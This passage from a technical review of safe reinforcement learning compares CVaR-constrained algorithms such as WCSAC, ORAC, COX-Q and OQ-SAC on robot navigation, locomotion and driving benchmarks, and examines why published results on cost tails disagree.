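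The third test was CityLearn, a simulation of a building's heating and cooling under random power cuts. An agent can store electricity in a battery but cannot affect when the cuts happen. At level 0.05 with a budget of 720, WCSAC had a return of −1,418 and a CVaR of 700, while ORAC had a return of −1,299 and a CVaR of 703. SAC-Lagrangian had a far better return, −606, but a CVaR of 861. Optimism recovered about a seventh of the return lost to the tail constraint. Tetteh and Fleming adapt ORAC's exploration in their own algorithm, OQ-SAC.

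### Keeping exploration within budget

McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC does not guarantee safety during training. By design, it sends the agent to places where the critics might be wrong about the cost. Sometimes the cost there will be as high as the pessimistic critic predicts, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) tries to limit the cost of exploration with an algorithm called COX-Q. It uses the same kind of optimistic bounds as ORAC but chooses the exploratory step differently. When the predicted mean cost is within the budget, the agent considers only return when choosing which way to explore. When the predicted mean cost is over budget, COX-Q adjusts the direction so that the step neither lowers return nor raises cost according to the optimistic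 estimates.

COX-Q then shortens any step that would take the predicted mean cost over the budget. If the budget is 10, the prediction is 8 and each unit of movement adds 4 to the predicted cost, the agent may move at most half a unit. A second rule reduces the maximum step when recent training costs have been too high. Both rules rely on the mean, so they control the average cost of exploration but not its tail.

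COX-Q also counters underestimation bias in the cost critics. The actor favors actions with low estimated costs, but some of those estimates are low only because the critics have underestimated the cost. COX-Q pools the quantiles from all its cost critics and discards some of the lowest before training on the rest, which raises the cost estimates.

On four speed-limited robots with a budget of 5, Li and colleagues report test costs close to zero and training costs near or below the budget over ten runs. Other algorithms exceeded the budget during training on at least one robot. (One of the four, the humanoid, tested little, because no baseline policy made it walk fast enough to break the limit.)

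The results differed on the five navigation tasks, which had a budget of 10. COX-Q's returns matched or exceeded those of the other algorithms, but removing its optimistic exploration made little difference. The reward and cost goals conflicted in fewer than 10 percent of early exploration steps, so COX-Q's adjustment seldom applied. Because discarding quantiles can suppress learning when costs are rare, Li and colleagues had also turned it off and trained the actor with a pessimistic CVaR instead. The critics still underestimated cost early on, and the agents exceeded the budget. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation, more than the method of exploration, is the main obstacle when costs are rare.

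They also tested COX-Q in SMARTS, a driving simulator with other vehicles that react to the agent. The table gives collisions and timeouts in 2,000 test episodes, and collisions and off-road events during 512,000 training steps. CAL is an earlier algorithm with deliberately high cost estimates. ORAC here has the same type of critics as COX-Q.

| Scenario and measure | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
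|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking, test collisions | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Overtaking, test timeouts | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Overtaking, training events | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection, test collisions | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| Intersection, training events | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction, test collisions | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| T-junction, training events | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

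COX-Q had at most about half as many training events as ORAC in all three scenarios. CAL had the fewest, but it crashed more often in the tests. These figures come from a single training run per algorithm and scenario, so small differences, such as between 12 and 18 collisions, mean little. None of the algorithms came close to meeting the cost limit of 0.01. Each collision adds a cost of 10, so the limit allows about one collision per thousand episodes, or two in the whole test.

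Li and colleagues say the main limitation of COX-Q is that the critics' disagreement may be unreliable. All the critics learn from the same pooled quantiles, so they may agree too much about actions just outside the data, where an exploring agent most needs their disagreement as a warning.

### Guarding against both at once

Disagreement is a reason to try something during exploration, but a reason to be careful once a robot is at work. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that it should then trigger a warning to the human operator.

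One way to build that caution into the policy is to pool the predictions of all the critics and take the CVaR of the combined distribution. According to *BCPPO* (2026), Stachowicz and Levine did this for returns in 2024. Pooling covers both kinds of uncertainty but does not distinguish them. Suppose the slip probability is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1, and one critic has learned each value. The pooled distribution has a slip probability of 0.05 and a CVaR at level 0.1 of 50, the same as if the slip probability were known to be 0.05.

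Another method averages the critics' separate CVaRs and adds a penalty equal to their standard deviation times a weight. The two CVaRs are 0 and 100, so their average and standard deviation are both 50, and a weight of one gives a total of 100. If both critics estimated the probability as 0.05, the total would be 50. The penalty makes the agent more careful only when the critics' CVaRs differ, which suits a fleet of robots that would all be affected by the same mistake. But the weight has no natural value, and the total is no longer the CVaR of any stated distribution.

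*BCPPO* uses a penalty of this kind in the policy's objective but constrains only the mean cost. The ensemble in Keswani and colleagues' SL-SAC is for rewards, so disagreement among its members doesn't measure ignorance of cost. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) applies the idea to driving. It estimates chance from the variance of the predicted distribution and ignorance from the divergence between critics. It then uses the total to adjust how strictly a separate safety controller corrects the car's actions.

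### CVaR as protection against a wrong model

CVaR assumes that the probabilities are known, yet it gives some protection when they are wrong. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the standard result for returns. For costs, with a finite set of possible episodes $\omega$, it reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{P'}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P'}[C] \;:\; P'(\omega) \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}P(\omega)\ \text{for every } \omega\Big\}.$$

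An imaginary adversary replaces the true probabilities $P$ with $P'$ to make the average cost as high as possible, but may not multiply any episode's probability by more than $1/\alpha$. For the 90-and-10 policy at level $\alpha = 0.1$, this limit is ten. The adversary raises the probability of an episode with cost 100 from 0.1 to 1, so the average cost becomes 100, which is the CVaR.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) restates this in terms of transition dynamics. At each step, an adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by factors whose product along any trajectory can be at most $\eta$. The highest expected cost it can cause is exactly the CVaR at level $1/\eta$.

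For example, suppose the robot makes two trips through the shortcut, each with a slip probability of 0.2. At level 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes consists of the 4 percent with two slips and 6 percent with one, so the CVaR is 140. The adversary can multiply the probability of any episode by at most ten. Using a factor of five to make the first slip certain leaves a factor of two, which raises the second slip probability to 0.4. The expected cost is then $100 + 0.4\times 100 = 140$, the same as the CVaR. Nested CVaR is extremely pessimistic because it gives the adversary a fresh factor of ten at each step, which is enough to make both slips certain and raise the cost to 200.

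A policy whose CVaR at level 0.1 is within budget therefore also has a mean cost within budget in any environment where no episode is more than ten times as likely as the model says. This is useful for a robot trained in an imperfect simulator. But the guarantee covers only the mean. Keeping the tail within budget as well takes a stricter level. If the true probability of an episode can be up to $\kappa$ times the modelled one, then

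$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\beta}^{\text{true}}(C) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_{\beta/\kappa}^{\text{model}}(C),$$

since the two factors multiply. To ensure tail safety at level 0.1 when episodes may be twice as likely as modelled, one has to train at level 0.05.

Small errors at every step also multiply, so they quickly reach the allowed factor. If all the errors are in the same direction over 1,000 steps, a total factor of ten allows each transition probability to be only about 0.23 percent higher than modelled.

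Chow and colleagues state the result for deterministic policies, and this condition matters. When the corridor robot chooses its route by a fair coin toss, its CVaR is 100. An adversary that can change only the floor can make every shortcut end in a slip, but the expected cost is then only 55. It would also have to bias the coin to reach 100. The designer knows the coin's probabilities, so for a stochastic policy part of the CVaR corresponds to a modelling error that cannot happen.

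*ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) makes the adversary a second learning agent. The adversary observes the transition probabilities and its remaining factor, and learns to change the probabilities to lower the first agent's return. Both agents can use ordinary algorithms for expected return. If their strategies are within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium, the first agent's CVaR is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The proof relies on Chow and colleagues' result so, like that result, it should be read as covering deterministic policies. The method must be able to read and change the transition probabilities, which in practice requires a simulator.

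The flaw that Hau and colleagues found in Chow and colleagues' planning method does not affect the equivalence, which holds for the cost of a given policy. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) describes another weakness of the planning method. If an episode starts so well that it cannot end in the worst tenth, the adversary gives that start a probability of zero. When such a start happens anyway, the method plans for the worst possible outcome from then on. This caution does not improve the CVaR, so the paper instead minimises the expected cost in these situations while keeping the CVaR at its optimum.

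The adversary can only multiply probabilities, so it can never produce an event to which the model assigns zero probability. If a simulator contains no wet floors, a policy trained there is not protected against slipping on them at any level of $\alpha$. An ensemble of critics trained in the same simulator would all rate the corridor as safe.

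## What experiments show about controlling the tail

The first version of WCSAC was evaluated in a small Safety Gym test in which a robot drives past a hazard to reach a goal. The hazard and goal never move, and only the robot's starting position changes between episodes. Each step inside the hazard costs 1, and the budget is 15. The results, reported in lead author Yang's dissertation, come from three training runs per algorithm and 100 test episodes per run.

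| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, no constraint | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian (mean constraint) | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its mean constraint, but the worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of 141.8, more than nine times the budget. The mean over all episodes was 14.3, so the worst tenth could average at most 143, which means that nearly all the cost came from those episodes. Compared with no constraint, the mean constraint lowered the average cost but more than doubled the cost of the worst episodes.

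Training on the CVaR at level 0.1 reduced that CVaR to 14.3, just within budget. Return fell only slightly, on a scale where a policy that acts at random scores −20.1. But choosing the level did not control the CVaR precisely. At α = 0.5, the constraint allowed a CVaR of 15, and the trained policy's CVaR was 3.6.

### Two spy games

This first version of WCSAC used the Gaussian critic. Yang and colleagues designed a pair of toy games called SpyGame to find out when the Gaussian assumption fails. A spy goes on missions, and each mission yields information (the reward) and leaves traces (the cost). For each mission, the agent chooses a number $a$ between 0 and 1. The cost is drawn uniformly between $0.5a$ and $1.5a$, and a higher $a$ also brings more reward.

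In the first game, every spy completes 100 missions with a total cost budget of 25. The total cost is a sum of many independent costs, so its distribution is close to a Gaussian. Both the Gaussian and the quantile critic produced policies that met the budget at level 0.1, though the Gaussian critic's policy was more conservative than necessary.

This is an easy test of tail control because the cost varies little. A spy who always chooses $a = 0.25$ has a mean cost of 25 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the CVaR at level 0.1 is about 26.3. Lowering $a$ to 0.238 is enough to satisfy the tail constraint.

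In the second game the budget is 15, and the agency retires a spy after five missions unless the average reward so far exceeds 0.15. Total costs fall into two clusters, a low one for spies who retire early and a high one for the rest. The quantile critic met the constraint at every level that Yang and colleagues tried. The Gaussian critic met it only at levels between 0.7 and 1. At stricter levels it exceeded the budget, and the excess grew as the level became stricter.

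Yang and colleagues conclude that a Gaussian underestimates the tail of a two-cluster distribution. This can happen, but it is an incomplete explanation under the rules of this game. Even a spy who always chooses $a = 0$ passes the check after five missions 77.5 percent of the time, so the low-cost cluster is always the smaller one. Suppose a fifth of spies retire at no cost and the others each cost 15. The mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 6, so the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 22.5 at level 0.1, while the true value is 15. At the start of the game, a critic with the correct mean and standard deviation would therefore overestimate the tail. The problem may be the learned variance, which can be too low when the critic trains on single sampled outcomes.

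### Robots among several hazards

Yang and colleagues next ran tests on two standard Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 25. In *PointGoal*, a simple robot has to reach goals among several hazards. In *CarButton*, a car-like robot has to press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving gremlins. They trained each algorithm ten times for 4.5 million steps and tested each final policy on 100 episodes. The comparison includes Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, which both constrain the mean cost. CPO limits how far each update can change the policy, while PPO-Lagrangian adds a safety multiplier to a widely used policy-learning algorithm.

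| Algorithm | *PointGoal* return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 | *CarButton* return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 28.85 | 62.77 | 71.59 | 21.36 | 201.06 | 247.13 |
| CPO | 21.48 | 42.99 | 50.39 | 3.62 | 80.16 | 116.31 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.81 | 24.47 | 30.11 | 0.45 | 26.18 | 35.09 |
| Gaussian critic, α = 1 | 23.08 | 40.39 | 61.19 | 11.45 | 65.03 | 80.86 |
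| Gaussian critic, α = 0.5 | 19.50 | 37.23 | 38.29 | 7.06 | 58.51 | 62.97 |
| Quantile critic, α = 1 | 15.46 | 23.41 | 28.74 | 1.40 | 24.02 | 32.34 |
| Quantile critic, α = 0.5 | 9.23 | 20.80 | 22.60 | 0.64 | 15.95 | 20.13 |

Only the quantile critic trained at α = 0.5 brought the average cost of the worst half of episodes within budget. The robot kept about a third of the unconstrained return on *PointGoal* but just 3 percent on *CarButton*, where it was safe mainly because it had almost stopped doing the task.

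Much of the quantile critic's advantage is unrelated to the tail. At α = 1, where both critics constrain the mean, the Gaussian version ended with a mean cost of 40.39 on *PointGoal* and the quantile version with 23.41. Yang and colleagues found that the Gaussian version's safety multiplier soon settled at a low value, as it would for a safe policy, because its critic was underestimating even the average cost. They suggest that quantile regression helps exploration and prevents overfitting, but they did not test this.

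The *PointGoal* figures for α = 0.5 are also oddly close together. The quantile critic has an overall mean of 20.80 and a worst-half average of 22.60, so the better half would have averaged 19.00. A typical episode would then be within two violations of the median, even though the task draws a new layout every time. Averaging episodes in groups before selecting the worst half would produce such a narrow gap, but the paper describes the figure as the average of the 500 worst episodes out of 1,000.

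In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Safety Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) present a multi-agent version of WCSAC. They use CVaR as a joint safety measure and claim higher reward and fewer violations than earlier methods. Having fewer violations overall does not necessarily mean a smaller tail, as the SAC-Lagrangian results in the single-hazard test showed.

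### Standard algorithms at level 0.1

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail at level 0.1 across a wider set of algorithms and tasks. They first tested five algorithms that constrain the mean cost, using three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. The five included TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, which both restrict how much the policy can change in one update. Each policy ran for 100 episodes, with the usual cost budget of 25.

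| Task | Algorithm | CVaR at 0.1 | Multiple of budget | Mean cost | Return | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PointGoal1* | TRPO-Lagrangian | 110 | 4.4 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| *PointGoal1* | SAC-Lagrangian | 116 | 4.6 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| *PointGoal1* | FOCOPS | 134 | 5.4 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| *PointGoal1* | CPO | 139 | 5.6 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| *PointGoal1* | PPO-Lagrangian | 229 | 9.2 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
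| *PointGoal2* | TRPO-Lagrangian | 350 | 14.0 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
| *PointGoal2* | SAC-Lagrangian | 455 | 18.2 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |
| *PointButton1* | FOCOPS | 246 | 9.8 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
| *PointButton1* | TRPO-Lagrangian | 353 | 14.1 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |

No algorithm was tail-safe on any task. The worst figure, 18.2 times the budget, comes from a single training run.

The paper's title, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describes only one row of this table, CPO, which had a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139. In every other row the mean was over budget too. Two of the twelve results from a second set of navigation experiments, described below, also have a mean within budget and a tail outside it. In the other 18 of the 21 results, the mean cost would have shown that the policy was unsafe, but not how bad the worst episodes were.

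### Four ways to tighten the constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then tested whether a stronger constraint would help. They tried four families of methods in 38 training runs, 29 on *PointGoal1* and nine on *PointButton1*, with one random seed per configuration.

Thirteen runs used feasibility gating, in which a critic estimates whether any violation lies ahead rather than how many. Its target is the larger of the current violation indicator and the discounted estimate for the next state. In one version, the policy optimizes for reward in states where the critic predicts that safety is feasible, and only for lower predicted danger in all other states.

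Another four runs included the remaining budget in the agent's state, following Sauté RL. Twelve kept an ordinary mean-cost critic but adjusted the safety multiplier using the tail of the costs from the last ten training episodes, measured either by CVaR or by the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The last nine combined such a multiplier with a critic that predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each state and action, so that the penalty could apply to particular risky decisions.

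All four families failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost increased, return fell towards zero, while the CVaR at level 0.1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On *PointButton1*, the two families that Tetteh and Fleming tried had returns near zero at every setting and CVaRs between 200 and 420. The methods with a multiplier kept a high return only at settings that left the multiplier close to zero, where their mean costs were far over budget.

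This looks more like a failure of training than an unavoidable trade-off between safety and reward. On *PointGoal1*, a robot that never moved would have a return near zero and would incur no cost unless it started inside a hazard. The heavily penalised policies also had returns near zero, but their CVaR was more than five times the budget. The algorithms therefore failed to find a much safer policy with about the same return.

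Tetteh and Fleming say their results do not isolate the cause. They suggest hazards may lie where the robot needs to cross, which would make it hard to penalise cost without also penalising progress. That could explain the loss of return, but not why the tail remained so high after the robot stopped making progress.

### Where the tail came under control

Tetteh and Fleming next adapted ORAC, which explores by being optimistic about poorly known actions, into OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR soft actor-critic). OQ-SAC has three reward critics and three quantile cost critics. During data collection, the agent samples an action and shifts it slightly in the direction that improves the critics' optimistic estimates. The policy learns from the critics' average estimates, with a penalty on the highest four of 16 predicted cost quantiles. Training therefore targets CVaR at level 0.25, while the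 test uses level 0.1.

OQ-SAC also keeps the safety multiplier fixed at a value chosen by hand for each task, so the budget of 25 does not appear in the training objective. The multiplier determines how heavily the method penalises tail cost, and the test then shows whether the penalty was large enough to meet the budget.

Tetteh and Fleming compared it with two mean-constrained algorithms on four navigation tasks and four speed-limited locomotion tasks, in which a robot earns reward for running. Most results are averages over three training runs of a million steps each.

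| Task | OQ-SAC return | CVaR at 0.1 | SAC-Lagrangian return | CVaR at 0.1 | PPO-Lagrangian return | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HalfCheetah* | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| *Hopper* | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| *Ant* | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| *Walker2d* | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |
| *PointGoal2* | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 | 5.5 | 297 |
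| *PointButton1* | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 | 7.0 | 242 |
| *CarButton1* | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 | 4.0 | 419 |
| *PointPush1* | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 | 0.6 | 396 |

Tetteh and Fleming call a method safe on a task only if every seed is tail-safe. OQ-SAC was safe on *HalfCheetah*, *Hopper* and *Ant*. On *Walker2d*, four of its five seeds were tail-safe and the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian was safe on *Ant* and *Walker2d*, and PPO-Lagrangian was not safe on any task. No method was safe on any navigation task.

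Three seeds are few for a test of this kind. One of the five *Walker2d* seeds was unsafe, and a random choice of three would have excluded it 40 percent of the time, making the method look safe.

Tetteh and Fleming tested which part of OQ-SAC mattered by removing its two main components one at a time on *HalfCheetah* and *Hopper*. One variant penalised the mean of the predicted costs instead of the tail. The other kept the tail penalty but dropped the optimistic shift. Both were tail-safe on every seed. On *Hopper*, their average returns were also higher than the full method's (1,246 and 1,162 against 877), although the differences are small compared with the spread between seeds. The experiment did not include a variant without both components, and every variant kept the fixed multiplier.

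A penalty on the mean can control the tail because the CVaR at level 0.1 is never more than ten times the mean. Any policy with a mean cost below 2.5 is therefore tail-safe for a budget of 25. OQ-SAC's average costs on the four locomotion tasks were 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 2.4. The robots had learned to stay under the speed limit almost all the time, so there was little cost left to control in the tail. These experiments provide little evidence on whether an algorithm can limit cost in the worst episodes while allowing a useful amount on average.

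Training to a stricter budget could also make the running robots safe. Tetteh and Fleming trained the two mean-constrained algorithms to budgets of 25, 10 and 5, with one seed per setting, and tested them all against a budget of 25. On *Hopper*, both algorithms had a CVaR of 0 when trained to a budget of 5, with returns of 1,000 and 1,319. On *HalfCheetah*, SAC-Lagrangian was safe when trained to a budget of 10 and had a return of 1,693, but PPO-Lagrangian was not safe at any setting.

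WCSAC with its Gaussian critic was safe on *HalfCheetah*, with a return of 2,756. It was also safe on *Ant*, but its return was −683, so it had not learned to run. It was unsafe on *Walker2d* and *Hopper*, with CVaRs of 34.3 and 179.8. Tetteh and Fleming fixed WCSAC's multiplier at 5, whereas the original adapts it, so these results don't quite test the published method. OQ-SAC's multipliers on these tasks were between 20 and 30.

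### Episodes that are both safe and rewarding

To explain the contrast between running and navigation, Tetteh and Fleming ran one OQ-SAC policy per task for 200 episodes and counted an episode as safe if its cost was at most 25. On *HalfCheetah* all episodes were safe, with a median return of 2,931. On *Walker2d* 99.5 percent were safe, with a median return of 2,962 among them. On *PointGoal2* the safe episodes had returns near zero. On *PointButton1* some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7 percent of episodes were safe. Tetteh and Fleming propose that an algorithm can control the tail when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. They present this as an association, not as a necessary or sufficient condition.

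Part of the association holds by definition. If the CVaR at level 0.1 is at most 25, then at least 90 percent of episodes cost 25 or less. Every tail-safe policy therefore has frequent safe episodes, and if its average return is high, many of those episodes will usually be rewarding. Counting safe, rewarding episodes under the finished policy is thus mostly another way of measuring its success. It would be more useful to know whether a count taken early in training, or under an unsafe policy, predicts which tasks can later be made safe.

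In the paper, an unsafe SAC-Lagrangian policy on *HalfCheetah* had costs in two separate clusters, with 85 of 200 episodes above ten times the budget. On *PointButton1* the costs were spread out, and only six episodes exceeded that level. Separate clusters may mean that the policy has already learned a safe way of behaving that further training could extend to every episode, but two policies are too few to tell.

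Tetteh and Fleming also varied the difficulty of one navigation task, *PointGoal1*, by training OQ-SAC with different numbers of hazards. They kept the multiplier at 0.06 and used one seed throughout.

| Hazards | Return | Safe episodes | Return in safe episodes | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
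| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

The tail grows with the number of hazards, except in the two-hazard run, where the robot did not learn the task. In that run, the robot stayed within budget in 94 of 100 episodes, but the other six must have had an average cost of at least 177 to produce a CVaR of 116.2. With one hazard, nine in ten episodes were both safe and rewarding, but the policy was still not tail-safe.

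With eight hazards, the usual number for this task, safe episodes earned about as much reward as the average episode, so the robot was not gaining reward by taking more risk in the high-cost episodes. Only some layouts let it reach its goals at low cost.

No setting in this experiment was tail-safe, but the penalty was mild. A robot that earns 27 over 1,000 steps earns 0.027 per step, so with a multiplier of 0.06, one violation cancels the reward from about two steps. On *HalfCheetah*, with a multiplier of 25, one violation cancelled the reward from nearly nine steps. A higher multiplier might have made the robot with one hazard safe with little loss of return, but Tetteh and Fleming do not report trying one.

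The researchers acknowledge a larger problem, which is that task type and cost structure are confounded. Every running task had at least one method that controlled the tail, and no navigation task did. The two groups differ in many ways. A running robot can avoid cost anywhere by slowing down, while a navigating robot must find its way through a new layout that its sensor shows only in part. The rewards also differ by a factor of about a hundred. Any of these differences could explain the result.

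### Why the results on *PointGoal* differ

Yang and colleagues report a quantile critic that controlled the tail on *PointGoal* and kept a third of the return. Tetteh and Fleming report that nothing they tried did so, including a quantile critic. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Yang and colleagues | Tetteh and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Safety Gym | Safety-Gymnasium |
| Training steps | 4.5 million | 1 million |
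| CVaR level | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Seeds per setting | 10 | 1 in the study of tighter constraints |
| Test episodes | 1,000, pooled over ten policies | 100 per policy |
| Actions in the test | Not stated | Mean of the action distribution |

The most obvious difference is the CVaR level. The worst tenth of episodes makes up a fifth of the worst half, so a policy with a CVaR of 130 at level 0.1 could have a CVaR as low as 26 at level 0.5. The choice of level could therefore, in principle, explain almost all of the disagreement.

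The other numbers that Yang and colleagues published rule this out, if they are correct. Their quantile policies had a mean of 20.80 and a worst-half average of 22.60. The better half therefore averaged 19.00, and every episode in the worse half cost at least that much. Even if four fifths of the worse half cost exactly 19.00, the remaining fifth would average 37, so the CVaR at level 0.1 was at most 37, which is over budget but far below 130. Either the policies were much safer than any that Tetteh and Fleming trained, or the narrow gap between the mean and the worst-half average is an artefact of how Yang and colleagues computed them.

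Pooling the test episodes doesn't explain the difference either. The CVaR of pooled episodes is never lower than the average of the separate CVaRs, so pooling can't have made the earlier results look better.

Training length and software are more likely causes, because even the mean costs differed between the studies for algorithms with the same name. PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 24.47 and a return of 17.81 in the earlier study, but 55 and 10.2 in the later one. It learns only from fresh experience and needs many steps, so a million may have been too few. CPO's mean cost instead fell from 42.99 to 19, and its return fell from 21.48 to 2.9. Longer training alone would not obviously produce both changes, so the implementations and their settings probably matter too.

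The two quantile algorithms also differed. Yang and colleagues used an implicit quantile network and updated the multiplier using the critic's predictions. Tetteh and Fleming used 32 fixed quantiles, updated the multiplier using recent episodes, and weighted training batches towards high-cost steps. They reran WCSAC only with its Gaussian critic, and only on the running tasks. The missing experiment is to train the quantile version of WCSAC for 4.5 million steps in Safety-Gymnasium and test it at both levels.

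The ORAC results of McCarthy and colleagues suggest that safe reinforcement learning methods can control the cost tail on *PointGoal1*. With episodes of 400 steps and a budget of 10, both WCSAC and ORAC kept the average CVaR at level 0.5 within budget while earning a high return. Shorter episodes give a trapped robot less time to accumulate cost, so these results may not carry over to episodes of 1,000 steps and level 0.1.

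Both main studies lost return on the harder button tasks, so their results are more similar than they first appear. Yang and colleagues made *CarButton* safe at level 0.5 by giving up 97 percent of the return. Tetteh and Fleming lost the return without achieving safety.

### Policy noise in the measurements

Tetteh and Fleming tested their policies with mean actions and a new layout at each reset, so their measurements contain no policy noise. Their navigation results therefore show only whether a deterministic policy can avoid very high cumulative costs when the layout varies.

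Neither the earlier paper by Yang and colleagues nor the matching chapter of Yang's dissertation states whether the test actions were sampled. This choice is often a software setting. In FSRL, a safe reinforcement learning library, the SAC-Lagrangian agent uses deterministic actions in tests by default. If Yang and colleagues sampled their actions, their cost distributions include spread from random action selection that the later distributions lack.

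Sampling actions would not necessarily raise the measured tail, because the noise can also free a stuck robot. The highest-cost navigation episodes in the later study contain long runs of violations, so a policy whose tail looks safe with sampled actions might look unsafe with mean actions.

In one run on *Ant* with an adaptive multiplier, the training log showed a return of 2,715 after 688,000 steps, but the finished policy scored −628 in a deterministic test. Tetteh and Fleming took this as a reason to use a fixed multiplier. However, the policy trained for more than 300,000 steps after that log entry and may have got worse during them, so the gap may have little or nothing to do with the switch from sampled to mean actions.

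None of these experiments varies policy noise and environment noise separately while measuring cost. Sakib and Flageat et al. came closest, but both measured reward. Sakib's repeated-seed design would also suit a trained navigation policy. An experimenter could run each of 100 layouts once with mean actions and many times with sampled actions, keeping the later goal positions the same. Varying the goal positions would then show how much of the tail the starting layout determines.
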